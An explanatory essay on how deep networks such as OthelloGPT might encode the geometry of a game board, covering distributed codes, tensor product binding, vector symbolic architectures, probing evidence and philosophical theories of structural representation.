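# How groups of neurons encode the geometry of a game board in deep networks

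## Neurons, activation vectors and the geometry of a board

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes internally. Board games are a common test case because they are small and their state and rules are exactly known. A network that predicts legal chess or Othello moves seems to need some record of where the pieces stand on the 64 squares. That record can be spread across the joint activity of many neurons, with no single neuron representing the board. It is harder to establish whether this activity also encodes how the squares relate to each other, such as which ones touch, which share a row or diagonal, and which a piece can reach in one move.

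### Neurons, directions and codes

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same input, and a deep network stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next.

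The output values of all the neurons at a given point in the network form a list called the activation vector. With 512 neurons, the list has 512 entries and can be treated as a single point in a 512-dimensional space. In *Neural population geometry*, a review covering both brains and artificial networks, Chung and Abbott (2021) call this space the neural state space. One reason they give for studying it is that neurons in complex tasks often respond to a mixture of variables, so listing what each neuron responds to can miss what the group encodes.

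A direction in this space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, for instance 0.6 times neuron 1 plus 0.8 times neuron 2. If those neurons output 3 and 4, the activation vector extends 5 units along the direction. That number can signal a fact, such as "this square is empty". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when every feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The features themselves may still be complicated functions of the input.

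In a local code, each fact has its own neuron. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts this with a scheme, called a group code here, in which a pattern over many neurons represents each item and each neuron helps represent many items. Hinton and colleagues favor group codes mainly because they generalize automatically. If the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, then weight changes that store "chimpanzees like onions" also raise the network's estimate that gorillas do. Orthogonal patterns (those at right angles to one another) prevent this spillover, which is useful for storing unrelated items but loses helpful generalization when the items are related.

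Group codes can also represent more features than they have dimensions, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues call superposition. The features' directions are then only nearly orthogonal, so when one feature is active, others appear faintly active too. This interference is small when few features are active at once. In the example that opens their paper, a network with two dimensions stores five features if each is usually absent.

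Most work on board states studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, such as words or, here, moves, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector starts the token's residual stream, which every later layer takes as input and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define the stream at any depth as the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. The other main component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, is a block of neurons that works on one token's stream at a time. A final weighted sum turns the last state of the stream into a score for each possible next token.

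The entries of the residual stream are not neurons, since no nonlinear function acts on them one by one. In theory, one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the weights that read and write it to match, and get a network with identical behaviour, so no single coordinate should be special. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that single coordinates do carry special significance in trained transformers, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. This matters little for board geometry, because rotation preserves the angles and distances between activation vectors, and therefore the arrangement of squares. The term "activation vector" therefore covers the residual stream as well.

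### State and geometry

The board state is what occupies each square at a given moment. *MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for building variants of Othello, marks each of the 64 squares as white, black or empty, which allows 3⁶⁴ (about 3.4 × 10³⁰) combinations, many of them impossible in real play. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labels discs relative to the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's.

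This list of the contents of the 64 squares doesn't show which squares are neighbours. Shuffling the entries would lose no information about the position, provided there was a key to the new order. The rules are what make neighbour relations matter. *MetaOthello* defines a game by a starting state, a rule that gives the legal moves in each state, and a rule that gives the new state after a move. In Othello, both rules depend on which squares lie in line with each other. Board geometry means these relations between squares, which are the same throughout every game.

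Chess has several geometries on one board, because each piece defines its own notion of closeness. The king steps to any touching square, so its distance between two squares is the larger of the row difference and the column difference. The rook connects squares in a shared row or column. The bishop connects squares on a shared diagonal and can never leave the colour it starts on. The knight jumps two squares one way and one square across. Counting the moves each piece needs on an empty board gives very different answers for the same pairs:

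| Squares | King | Rook | Bishop | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 | 1 | 1 | never | 3 |
| a1 and b2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| a1 and b3 | 2 | 2 | never | 1 |
| a1 and h8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The corners a1 and h8 are as far apart as possible for a king but one move apart for a bishop. No single arrangement of 64 points can reproduce all four columns as distances, although separate groups of directions within one activation vector could each encode one. Saying that a network encodes "the geometry of the board" is therefore incomplete without specifying which relation between squares it encodes.

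Othello needs fewer relations. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, play starts with two black and two white discs on the centre squares, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. Suppose one row holds a black disc in column 1, white discs in columns 2, 3 and 4, and nothing in column 5. Black may play column 5, which flips the three white discs. If column 3 were empty, the same move would flip nothing along that row.

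Lines can run along rows, columns or diagonals, and one move may enclose discs along several lines, all of which must flip. Only lines that start at the new disc count, so discs enclosed as a side effect of the flips stay as they are. A player with no capturing move forfeits the turn. Discs never change squares, but their colour can change many times. Whether a square is occupied therefore depends only on whether someone has played there, while the colour of its disc depends on the order of play and on later captures. The relations a network needs for Othello are which squares share a line and their order along it.

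### OthelloGPT

Most of this research examines OthelloGPT, a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues built in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It is a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that it has 25.3 million parameters, which is small for a language model. OthelloGPT takes a list of moves and predicts the next one. The main version was trained on 20 million games in which each move was chosen at random from the legal ones, without regard to strategy.

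Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are filled at the start. Li and colleagues use letters for rows, so B4 lies directly below A4, but A4 is token 4 and B4 is token 12. Tokens 27 and 28 are consecutive, but they stand for D3 and D6, which have two centre squares between them. The network gets no information from the numbers anyway, because each token starts with its own random vector. It can therefore represent A4 and B4 as adjacent only if it learns to do so in training.

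On games outside the training set, Li and colleagues found that the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. A second version, trained on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games and tested on the rest, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy without the games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the released network and found that its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions. The figure drops to 98.67% after a forfeited turn, which the move list does not mark.

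Whether a move is legal in Othello depends on straight lines of squares, so a network this accurate on unfamiliar games must encode somewhere in its weights which squares lie in line. We can't tell from this accuracy alone whether the vectors for the squares are themselves arranged like a board.

### Two codes for 64 squares

Two invented codes show the difference. I compare their vectors using cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones.

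Code A gives each of the 64 squares its own orthogonal direction, which a space of 512 dimensions has ample room for. An observer can tell all the squares apart, but the vectors for any two squares have cosine similarity 0. The vectors for a1 and a2 are as unlike as those for a1 and h8, so no measurement of the vectors would reveal which squares touch. This holds whether each direction is a single neuron (a local code) or a mixture of many (a group code), so spreading information over many neurons does not by itself create any geometry.

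Code B uses 16 neurons, one for each row and one for each column. The square a1 switches on "row 1" and "column a" and leaves the other 14 off, so its vector has two entries of 1 and a length of √2. The square h1 also switches on "row 1", so the dot product of the two vectors is 1. Dividing by the product of their lengths, √2 × √2, gives a cosine similarity of 1/2. Every square has this similarity to the 14 others in its row or column and a similarity of 0 to the remaining 49.

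Code B therefore matches the rook's geometry exactly, but not the others. Along row 1, the neighbour b1 is no closer to a1 than the far corner h1, because the code doesn't represent the order of the columns. The diagonal neighbour b2 has similarity 0 to a1, the same as the distant h8. Hinton and colleagues discuss nearly the same two schemes for locating a dot on a plane. The first uses one unit per small zone, and the second uses a separate group of units for each coordinate.

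The codes also differ in whether they can store a whole position. With Code A, a network can do this in one activation vector by adding a square's direction for a black disc, subtracting it for a white one, and leaving it out for an empty square. Because the directions are orthogonal, the vector's extent along the direction for c4 gives only the content of c4. This method fails with Code B because black discs on a1 and b2 switch on the same four neurons as black discs on a2 and b1. This is a failure of binding, the encoding of which content belongs to which square.

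We can make three separate claims about a real network, and evidence for one may not bear on the others. The weakest is that the activation vector encodes what is on each square, as in Code A. Another is that the codes for squares are arranged like the board, meaning that similarities between them follow a specified relation between squares. Code B does this for shared rows and columns, even though it cannot represent a board position.

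The remaining claim is that the network uses the arrangement. A network's residual stream could contain both codes, in separate sets of dimensions, while its later layers compute legal moves from Code A alone. Researchers would find a pattern of rows and columns, but scrambling it would not change any moves. The network could still follow every line on the board without error, because its later weights can specify which of the 64 orthogonal directions to combine for each line.

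## How a group of neurons could encode relations between squares

Code B, the row-and-column code, can't distinguish discs on a1 and b2 from discs on a2 and b1. Both pairs of vectors add up to (1, 1, 1, 1) across the four active neurons, which represent column a, column b, row 1 and row 2. The sum shows which rows and columns are in use but not which row goes with which column, which is known as the binding problem.

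Hinton and colleagues describe a second form of this problem that arises even with one disc on the board. Suppose a later neuron should fire only for dark squares. The squares a1 and b2 are dark, while a2 and b1 are light. For each square, the neuron adds one weight for the column and one for the row. The totals for the two dark squares add up to the sum of all four weights, and so do the totals for the two light squares. The dark squares therefore can't both exceed a threshold that both light squares miss. This means one weighted sum over Code B can't recover even a square's colour, which limits where a bishop can move.

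One remedy is to use a separate neuron for every combination of row and column. Hinton and colleagues consider this very inefficient in general, because locating a point on a plane twice as precisely takes four times as many neurons. But a board fixed at 8 by 8 needs only 64 neurons, compared with 16 when 8 neurons encode the rows and 8 encode the columns.

### Multiplying squares by contents

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed a more general solution, the tensor product representation. It describes any structure as a set of roles (positions) and the fillers that occupy them. On a board, the squares are the roles and their contents are the fillers.

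Each square s gets a role vector r(s), which is a square embedding, and each content c gets a filler vector f(c). To bind a content to a square, the network multiplies every entry of the role vector by every entry of the filler vector. The result is a grid of numbers called the outer product, written r(s) f(c)ᵀ, where the ᵀ means that the second vector is laid on its side. Adding up the grids for all the squares gives the whole position:

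B = Σₛ r(s) f(y(s))ᵀ

Here y(s) is the content of square s. To check whether square s has content c, a later layer computes r(s)ᵀ B f(c), a weighted sum of the entries of B. This equals the sum over all squares t of r(s)·r(t) times f(y(t))·f(c). If the role vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, every term except t = s is zero. If the filler vectors are also orthogonal and have length 1, the remaining term is 1 when the content matches and 0 when it doesn't.

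Take the 2-by-2 block again, with role vectors that involve all four role neurons in every square:

- r(a1) = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
- r(b1) = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)
- r(a2) = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)
- r(b2) = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Let black be (1, 0) and empty be (0, 1). B then has four rows and two columns, and the two positions that Code B confuses give different grids:

| Row of B | Black on a1 and b2 | Black on a2 and b1 |
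|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Multiplying B by the vector for black gives B's first column, which is (1, 0, 0, 1) in the first position. The dot product of that column with r(a1) is ½(1 + 1) = 1, so a1 holds a black disc. In the second position, the column is (1, 0, 0, −1) and the dot product is 0.

The number of dimensions needed is the length of the role vectors times the length of the filler vectors. With 64 independent roles and three possible contents, Othello needs 192 dimensions, which fit into the 512 of OthelloGPT's residual stream. Chess has 13 possible contents for a square (six kinds of piece in two colours, or nothing), so it would need 64 × 13 = 832 dimensions, which would not fit into 512 without some compression.

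### Similar squares and clean readout

Orthogonal role vectors make each square easy to read, but like Code A, they don't encode the board's geometry. Neighbouring squares can have similar role vectors only if those vectors aren't orthogonal, and then reading one square also picks up some of the information about its neighbours.

Smolensky derives how much the content of one square mixes into the reading of another. If a later layer reads square s using its role vector r(s), the result also includes the content of another square t, with a relative weight of cos θ times the length of r(t) divided by the length of r(s), where θ is the angle between the two vectors. For example, if r(a1) is (1, 0) and r(b1) is (0.6, 0.8), reading a1 returns its own content plus 0.6 times the content of b1.

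A network can avoid the leak if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky proves that each role then has an "unbinding vector" that retrieves its filler exactly. For a1 in this example, that vector is (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with r(a1) and 0 with r(b1). Its length is 1.25, so it also amplifies random noise in the activations by a quarter. A network with 64 or more role dimensions can therefore arrange its squares like a board and still read each one without leakage, though with some added noise.

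If there are fewer dimensions than squares, the role vectors can't all be independent, so the contents of one square can leak into the readout of another. Smolensky calculates that for random role vectors of N dimensions, the expected size of each leak falls as 1/√N. He estimates that in the worst case, where all the leaks add up, 64 squares would need about 2,500 role dimensions before the total leak dropped below the signal. He notes that real errors have both signs, so they would partly cancel and the total would be much smaller.

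Code B's vectors can't serve as the square embeddings in this scheme. Because r(a1) + r(b2) equals r(a2) + r(b1), the two ambiguous positions would still produce identical grids. The row and column vectors have to be multiplied together first. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) gives such a version for Othello, which multiplies a row vector, a column vector and a content vector. Each extra factor multiplies the number of dimensions, so the size grows exponentially with the number of things bound together (*Recursive Binding on a Budget*, 2026).

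The similarity of two squares in a row-by-column product is the similarity of their rows times the similarity of their columns. If each row and each column has its own single neuron, the product has one neuron per square and encodes no geometry. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) makes the general point that single-neuron roles reduce the tensor product to a set of separate slots, while role vectors spread over many neurons can carry information about structure. Suppose instead that the similarity between rows halves with every row of separation, and likewise for columns. Then a1 has similarity 0.5 to b1 but only 0.25 to b2, the same as to c1. This is the geometry of a piece that moves one square at a time along rows and columns, whereas a king on a1 can reach b2 in one move but needs two to reach c1.

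### One direction for each square and content

A network could also give each combination, such as "black on c4", its own unrelated direction, without representing the parts separately. Binding is not a problem, because each feature already specifies its square. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, consider the equivalent for language, with separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". They think language models are unlikely to do this, because they would need an independent vector for every word in every position. This objection has little force for Othello, which would need only 192 vectors.

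This code doesn't explicitly represent any relation between squares. It needs as many dimensions as the full-size tensor product. Superposition doesn't reduce that number by much, because it depends on few features being active at once, and nearly every square holds a disc late in a game.

The two codes are hard to tell apart at full size. Lee and colleagues show that a tensor product model with 64 role dimensions can relabel any 192 separate directions. A good fit is therefore evidence of shared parts only if the model is too small to store each direction separately.

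### Compressed binding

The tensor product turns two vectors of n numbers into a grid of n² numbers. Vector symbolic architectures are schemes that compress this grid to n numbers. Holographic representations, for example, use circular convolution, which adds together all the grid entries whose row and column numbers have the same sum, wrapping round at n. The network can then recover a square's content only approximately, because the bindings for other squares add noise.

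Compressing the tensor product requires longer vectors, which offsets part of the saving. In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), tensor products of 20-dimensional vectors worked well for sequences of digits, but two compressed methods, entry-by-entry multiplication and circular convolution, failed at that size. At 60 dimensions, entry-by-entry multiplication did about as well as the tensor product, while circular convolution learned only one of two workable ways of numbering the positions. The compressed result still has only 60 numbers, compared with 400 in the tensor product of two 20-dimensional vectors.

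Compression adds no geometry when the vectors for squares are random, but a variant built on angles does. Each entry of a square's vector is a point on a circle, stored as two ordinary numbers, and binding two vectors adds their angles. The angle in each entry changes by one fixed amount per column and another per row, so moving one square to the right adds the same list of angles wherever the move starts. One vector can therefore stand for "right" and another for "up". Binding them gives a diagonal step, and binding "right" repeatedly moves along a row. Of all these schemes, this one makes lines of movement most explicit. It has no built-in edge, though, so a step right from h1 gives a valid vector for a square that doesn't exist.

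Chung, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture*, trained a code of this kind on a 10-by-10 grid with four moves. They withheld a fifth of the combinations of square and move. The angle code predicted the right destination for 87.5% of the withheld combinations, compared with between 0% and 1.25% for three standard networks. Over 20 moves in a row, its accuracy fell to 34.6%, or to 61.4% when the researchers regularly replaced the predicted vector with the closest stored one. Squares that were further apart also had less similar vectors. But the researchers built the angle arithmetic into the model and trained it to make moves work as multiplication. Their result shows what such a code can do, but gives no reason to expect that a transformer trained on move lists would learn it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational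 Composition in Neural Networks*, say that tensor-based schemes like this don't obviously map onto deep learning architectures, and describe the evidence from trained networks as mixed.

### Surfaces on which distance has meaning

The simplest map of the board uses two neurons, one for the column number and one for the row number. Using their activations as coordinates places the squares on a flat grid, with the same distances between them as on the board. But a weighted sum of the two numbers is always largest at an edge of the board, so a later neuron that relies on such a sum could not respond to d4 alone.

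Bending the sheet solves this. Seven neurons can encode the columns, with neuron k on if the column lies beyond the kth. Column a has none on, b has one, and h has all seven. The output of neuron 3 minus that of neuron 4 is 1 for column d and 0 for every other column. Each step along the row switches on a different neuron, so the path turns at a right angle at every step. The straight-line distance between the vectors for a1 and h1 is √7 (about 2.6), although they are seven steps apart along the path. With seven more neurons for the rows, the squared distance between the vectors for any two squares equals the number of single steps along rows and columns needed to get from one square to the other. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a similar pattern in the language model BERT. After a linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' vectors approximates the number of steps between them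 in the sentence's grammatical tree.

Hinton and colleagues' coarse coding also produces a bent surface. Each neuron covers a large circular zone that overlaps with others, and a point activates every neuron whose zone it falls in. This locates a single point precisely with few neurons, but it blurs points that are crowded together, as they are on an Othello board. Because nearby points share most of their zones, they also tend to have similar effects on later neurons. Hinton and colleagues conclude that the method works when the effect needed for a point is roughly the average of those needed for its neighbours. Square colour is about the worst case, since every square differs in colour from all the squares it shares a side with.

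On its own, the 14-neuron surface has the same binding problem as Code B. It can record where the last move was, but not a full board position. To represent a full position, it has to supply the roles in a tensor product, as Smolensky does with overlapping peaks of activity for points in time. An exact readout then requires at least 64 role dimensions again.

### What an experimenter would find

Most of these codes add up one vector for each square and its content. If those vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can recover the whole board, so high probe accuracy doesn't show which of these codes a network uses. Smolensky points out that if all later processing were linear, networks using single-neuron and distributed versions of a tensor product would behave equivalently, because a linear map converts one into the other. They would still differ in how damage affects them and in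 what they can easily learn. Real networks are nonlinear, so the choice may matter more, but researchers still have to distinguish the codes by how their vectors are arranged.

| Code | Similarity between squares | Vector for a square–content pair left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per pair | No pattern required | Not predictable |
| Tensor product, unrelated squares | None | Predictable from the square and the content |
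| Tensor product, rows times columns | Row similarity times column similarity | Predictable, even from row, column and content |
| Angle code | Depends only on the row and column gaps | Predictable, with noise |
| Bent surface used as roles | Falls with distance along the surface | Predictable from the square and the content |

Testing the model on a pair left out of the fitting gives stronger evidence than comparing raw similarities between activation vectors. McCoy and colleagues fitted their tensor product model to sentences without ever showing it "scientist" as a subject, and it still worked when "scientist" appeared there. Their model allows for a final linear map that stretches, rotates and shifts the grid, and stretching changes the angles between vectors. A network could therefore use row-by-column roles without showing the expected similarities. Squares that often hold the same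 colour might also end up with similar vectors for that reason alone, even if the network doesn't use those roles.

### Whether the relations have to be in the activity

Wattenberg and Viégas argue that researchers who list a network's feature directions will miss how the features combine. Adding a vector for a duck to one for a capybara describes a scene with both animals, but doesn't specify which one is sitting on the other. If a network represents such relations by applying a different matrix to the features in each position, a search for directions will find many separate vectors for one concept, which they call echo features. On a board, "black" would appear 64 times, and the list would not show that these entries are related. Rare combinations, such as a white king on a8 in chess, might be missing from the list. They also warn that the best direction for predicting a fact may differ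 from the best one for changing the network's behaviour, because a probe can use an echo that later layers don't use. They describe these arguments as conjectural.

The squares of a board never move, so later layers can store the relations between them in their weights, as they could with Code A. In the Othello row with a black disc in column 1, white discs in columns 2 to 4 and column 5 empty, a single neuron can detect that Black may play column 5. It adds up five readings, each 1 if the square has the required content and 0 if not, and subtracts 4. After negative values are set to zero, the output is 1 only if all five conditions hold. There are 960 such patterns, counting every starting square, direction and number of enclosed discs, but leaving out the four centre squares because they are never empty. With one neuron for each pattern, a network could find every legal move from a list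 that contains no geometry.

I think the reply shows that a list of patterns could work for Othello. But the patterns in the list share nothing. Each of the 960 neurons has to learn its own line, and training on row 1 doesn't help with row 2. Twenty million random games provide plenty of examples of every line, so OthelloGPT's training puts little pressure on it to find a more compact solution. A network that correctly predicted a capture along a line where it had seen none in training would be much harder to explain with a list.

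## When a structured activity pattern counts as a representation

If researchers found that OthelloGPT's vectors for the 64 squares lie in a board-like arrangement, it would still be unclear whether the network represents the board or merely contains a pattern that resembles it. Philosophers of cognitive science have argued for decades about what distinguishes the two, mostly with brains in mind.

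### Information

Smoke carries information about fire because the two go together. By the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is true if the probability that it is true is 1, given the state and normal background conditions. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability. Goldstein and Levinstein connect this idea with probes in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, because a probe that recovers a fact from a network's activations shows that the activations carry information about it. Their example is OthelloGPT, where Li and colleagues trained probes with an error rate of only 1.7%.

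Carrying information about the board is a weak condition for representing it. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, every effect carries information about its cause, so a theory that required nothing more would find representations everywhere. In Othello, the moves determine the position, so a list of moves carries complete information about the board, as would an activation vector that stored the list in scrambled form. A powerful enough probe could recover the position from either one, but only by computing it from the moves itself.

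The idea that a state represents whatever it carries information about also fails for board geometry, because the geometry never changes. The squares a1 and b1 touch in every game, so the probability that they touch is 1 whatever state the network is in. On Dretske's definition, every state carries this information. If a state must raise the probability to carry the information, no state carries it. Information can help explain how a network represents that c4 is empty, but not how it represents that c4 is next to c5.

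### Structural correspondence

A road map shows that two towns are close by placing their dots close together. In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a more abstract kind of resemblance for mental states. The mental state for a shape need not have that shape, but similar shapes should have similar mental states. They called this a second-order relation because it matches relations between mental states with relations between shapes.

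Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a formal definition based on the work of the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Take a set of internal states v₁, v₂, … with a relation V between them, and a set of external things h₁, h₂, … with a relation H between them. There is a structural correspondence if some function f maps the states onto the things so that, for every pair of states,

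V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

The definition requires that two states stand in relation V exactly when the things they map to stand in relation H. In Code B, the row-and-column code, let V be "has a cosine similarity of 1/2" and let H be "shares a row or column". If each vector maps to its own square, the definition holds for every pair, but it fails if H is changed to "touches".

V and H can be different kinds of relation. The standard example is the rat hippocampus, a brain region whose "place cells" each fire most when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, though Artiga notes that they don't generally lie near each other in the brain. Co-activation between cells therefore corresponds to distance between places. A network could likewise encode the relations between squares in something other than the distances between their vectors.

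### The triviality objection

The definition is far too easy to satisfy because it places no limit on what V can be. For example, the 64 orthogonal vectors of Code A can be assigned to squares in any order. A board has 210 pairs of touching squares, and V can be defined to hold only for the 210 pairs of vectors with the matching labels. The correspondence is then perfect, but it comes entirely from the labels, so any 64 distinct objects, such as grains of sand, would also satisfy the definition.

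We can block this trick by allowing only relations that we can measure without the labels, such as distance, but this doesn't settle which state stands for which square. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change which squares touch, so any correspondence that preserves this relation has eight versions. If the relation is sharing a row or column, there are 2 × (8!)², or about 3.25 billion, versions, because we can reorder the eight rows and the eight columns in any way and also swap rows with columns. We therefore can't identify the vector for a1 from Code B's similarities alone. We also need information about the input, in this case which vector appears when a player moves to a1.

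### Exploited correspondences

Shea replies to the triviality objection that a correspondence counts only if the system exploits it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) repeats Shea's example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Some mapping might match their hues to relations in the outside world. But nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so the match is irrelevant to what the brain represents.

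Artiga uses a test for exploitation that Shea and others have proposed. If strengthening a correspondence makes a system more likely to succeed, and weakening it makes success less likely, that is evidence that the system exploits it. Some crickets have hearing cells that detect the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times as fast when ultrasound is present, and this ratio corresponds to a ratio between sound frequencies. If a drug changed the firing ratio to 100 but the cell still switched on and off at the right times, the cricket would escape just as well. It therefore exploits the cell's two states, not the ratio between their firing rates.

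The test creates a problem for claims based on the angles between square vectors. Stretching or skewing a network's residual stream, like rotating it, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged if the weights that write and read the stream change to match. A transformer's normalization steps, which rescale each vector according to its overall size, are the only exception and must be adjusted too. If the vectors for the 64 squares are linearly independent, some combination of stretching and skewing makes them all orthogonal. The network would then predict the same moves without any of its board-like similarities. A match between cosine similarity and board distance can therefore be a real feature of a trained network without contributing anything to its output.

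Some relations between vectors hold however the space is stretched. In Code B, subtracting the vector for a1 from that for b1 gives the same result as subtracting the vector for a2 from that for b2. This difference is the step from column a to column b, and stretching the space keeps it equal across rows. A later layer could find a square's neighbour by adding the step, but this would fail if the step varied from row to row.

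Williams describes a language-model experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They extracted the vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw", then added it while the model was processing other countries. The output became "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it made the right capital more likely without making it the model's answer. Williams treats the result as suggestive evidence that later processing depends on a relation between vectors. The equivalent for a board would be one vector that changes the code for any square into the code for the adjacent square in the next column.

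### When the relation is in the connections

A network can also use a correspondence that doesn't involve the arrangement of its square vectors. The network that stores Othello's capturing patterns in 960 neurons and uses Code A for the squares does this. Let V be "some pattern neuron reads both of these directions". V matches a relation on the board, since each neuron reads only squares that lie in line. Rewiring a neuron to read squares out of line would produce illegal predictions, so the correspondence passes the test.

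Artiga discusses an animal case with the same structure. Bees learn to associate a colour with nectar. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, the bees there learn a link between pink and nectar that fails once the paint is gone, while bees near a field of sunflowers learn a link that lasts. The bees' success depends on whether the link between two internal states matches a real link between two things, but no separate part of the bee responds to the strength of the link.

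Shea's own definition requires a component that responds to the relation between states, so the bees' associations probably fail it. The 960 pattern neurons fail it too. They connect squares in line, but no component takes two squares and responds to whether they line up. Artiga sets out five definitions of structural representation, each stricter than the last. The board examples here are additions to his animal ones:

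| What the definition adds | Animal example | Board-game equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The correspondence helps explain why the states are useful | Cricket's ultrasound cell | 64 directions, each read on its own |
| The system uses relations between states | Bee's link between colour and nectar | Neurons that each store one capturing pattern |
| Some component responds to the relation | Neurons that detect when others fire together | A component that detects whether two squares line up |
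| The system performs several kinds of operation on the states | Insect comparing a remembered view with the current one | Components that add steps and compare distances |
| The system uses the states without current input | Rat's place cells firing in sequence before a run | A search through moves that nobody has played |

The third definition distinguishes a network that stores every line separately from one that has something like a general notion of a line, which could extend to lines absent from its training data.

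### Which success, and which structure

Williams separates exploitation in Shea's sense into two parts. Causal sensitivity means the internal relation affects later processing. Success relevance means the system does well because this relation matches something outside it. To show why both matter, he imagines that distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to those distances between patterns, the match with the asteroids does not help explain how the frog catches flies.

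A more realistic worry is that a network's internal states match one structure only because they match another. A language model's colour vectors may resemble human colour perception, but the model may be using their match with how people use colour words. Likewise, a network trained on Othello moves might arrange its vectors for the squares according to patterns in the move lists. If neighbouring squares tend to appear in similar contexts, that arrangement will look like a board.

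Williams proposes adjusting the internal arrangement toward each of two candidate structures and seeing which change improves performance more. This works only if the structures differ somewhere. With capitals, they differ on Australia, which people mention with Sydney more often than with Canberra. On an Othello board, the corners would be a good place to look for a difference. A disc in a corner can never flip, because no line through it has squares on both sides. The four corners therefore behave alike. An arrangement based on behaviour would put them together, while one based on distance would put them at the extremes.

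The closest existing experiment Williams describes is by Chen and colleagues. They used probes to find the directions along which two language models seemed to encode latitude and longitude, then shifted the activations for city names along those directions. Moving them away from the true coordinates made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while moving them closer helped only a little. Williams points out that the experiment tested no rival structure. He also objects that the researchers scored answers as true or false, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

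On his account, a system's training determines what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but most people hadn't heard yet, a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that would remain the most likely next word, but a model also trained to give correct answers would fail if it gave that answer.

This distinction makes little difference for OthelloGPT's main version. Its training games were random, so the likely next moves are exactly the legal moves. The distinction matters more for the version trained on championship games, where a legal move that no expert would make is a poor prediction. An accurate record of the board would explain only part of that version's success, because the model would also have to predict how experts play.

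### The possibility of error

An activity pattern counts as a representation only if it can be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons in the visual cortex that detect edges. In some illusions, these neurons misrepresent the scene by firing when there is no edge. Correlation alone can't explain how a pattern can be wrong. Suppose c4 is black in 98% of the cases where a pattern appears and white in the other 2%. These figures describe how reliable the pattern is, but they don't make the white cases errors, because the pattern might instead stand for "c4 is black, or it is white in one of these unusual positions".

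Coelho Mollo and Millière take the missing standard from the theory of biological functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping is what past hearts did that helped their owners survive and reproduce. A heart that doesn't pump is therefore malfunctioning. Training plays a similar role for networks, because it keeps and strengthens internal states that improve predictions. In their view, OthelloGPT's directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" developed because they helped predict legal moves, so their function is to track the contents of squares, and a direction that signals "mine" for an opponent's disc is in error. As support, they cite an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues changed the encoded owner of a disc and the predicted moves changed to match.

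Training rewarded only correct predictions of the next token, not a correct board. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction is only the immediate function of an internal state, which may acquire a further function from how it helps prediction. The comparison with hearts supports them, since natural selection favors pumping only because it helps animals survive and reproduce. They also argue that tracking a state of the world is more efficient than memorizing the many token sequences that can describe it. In Othello, different orders of play can lead to the same position. But they expect pretraining to have this effect only in limited domains, and they describe games as a special case because the rules define success clearly.

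This argument is harder to apply to board geometry. The arrangement of the vectors for the board's squares has a function only if it helped the network during training. If the arrangement is a by-product of patterns in the moves, it is not a mistake for two distant squares to have vectors that are close together.

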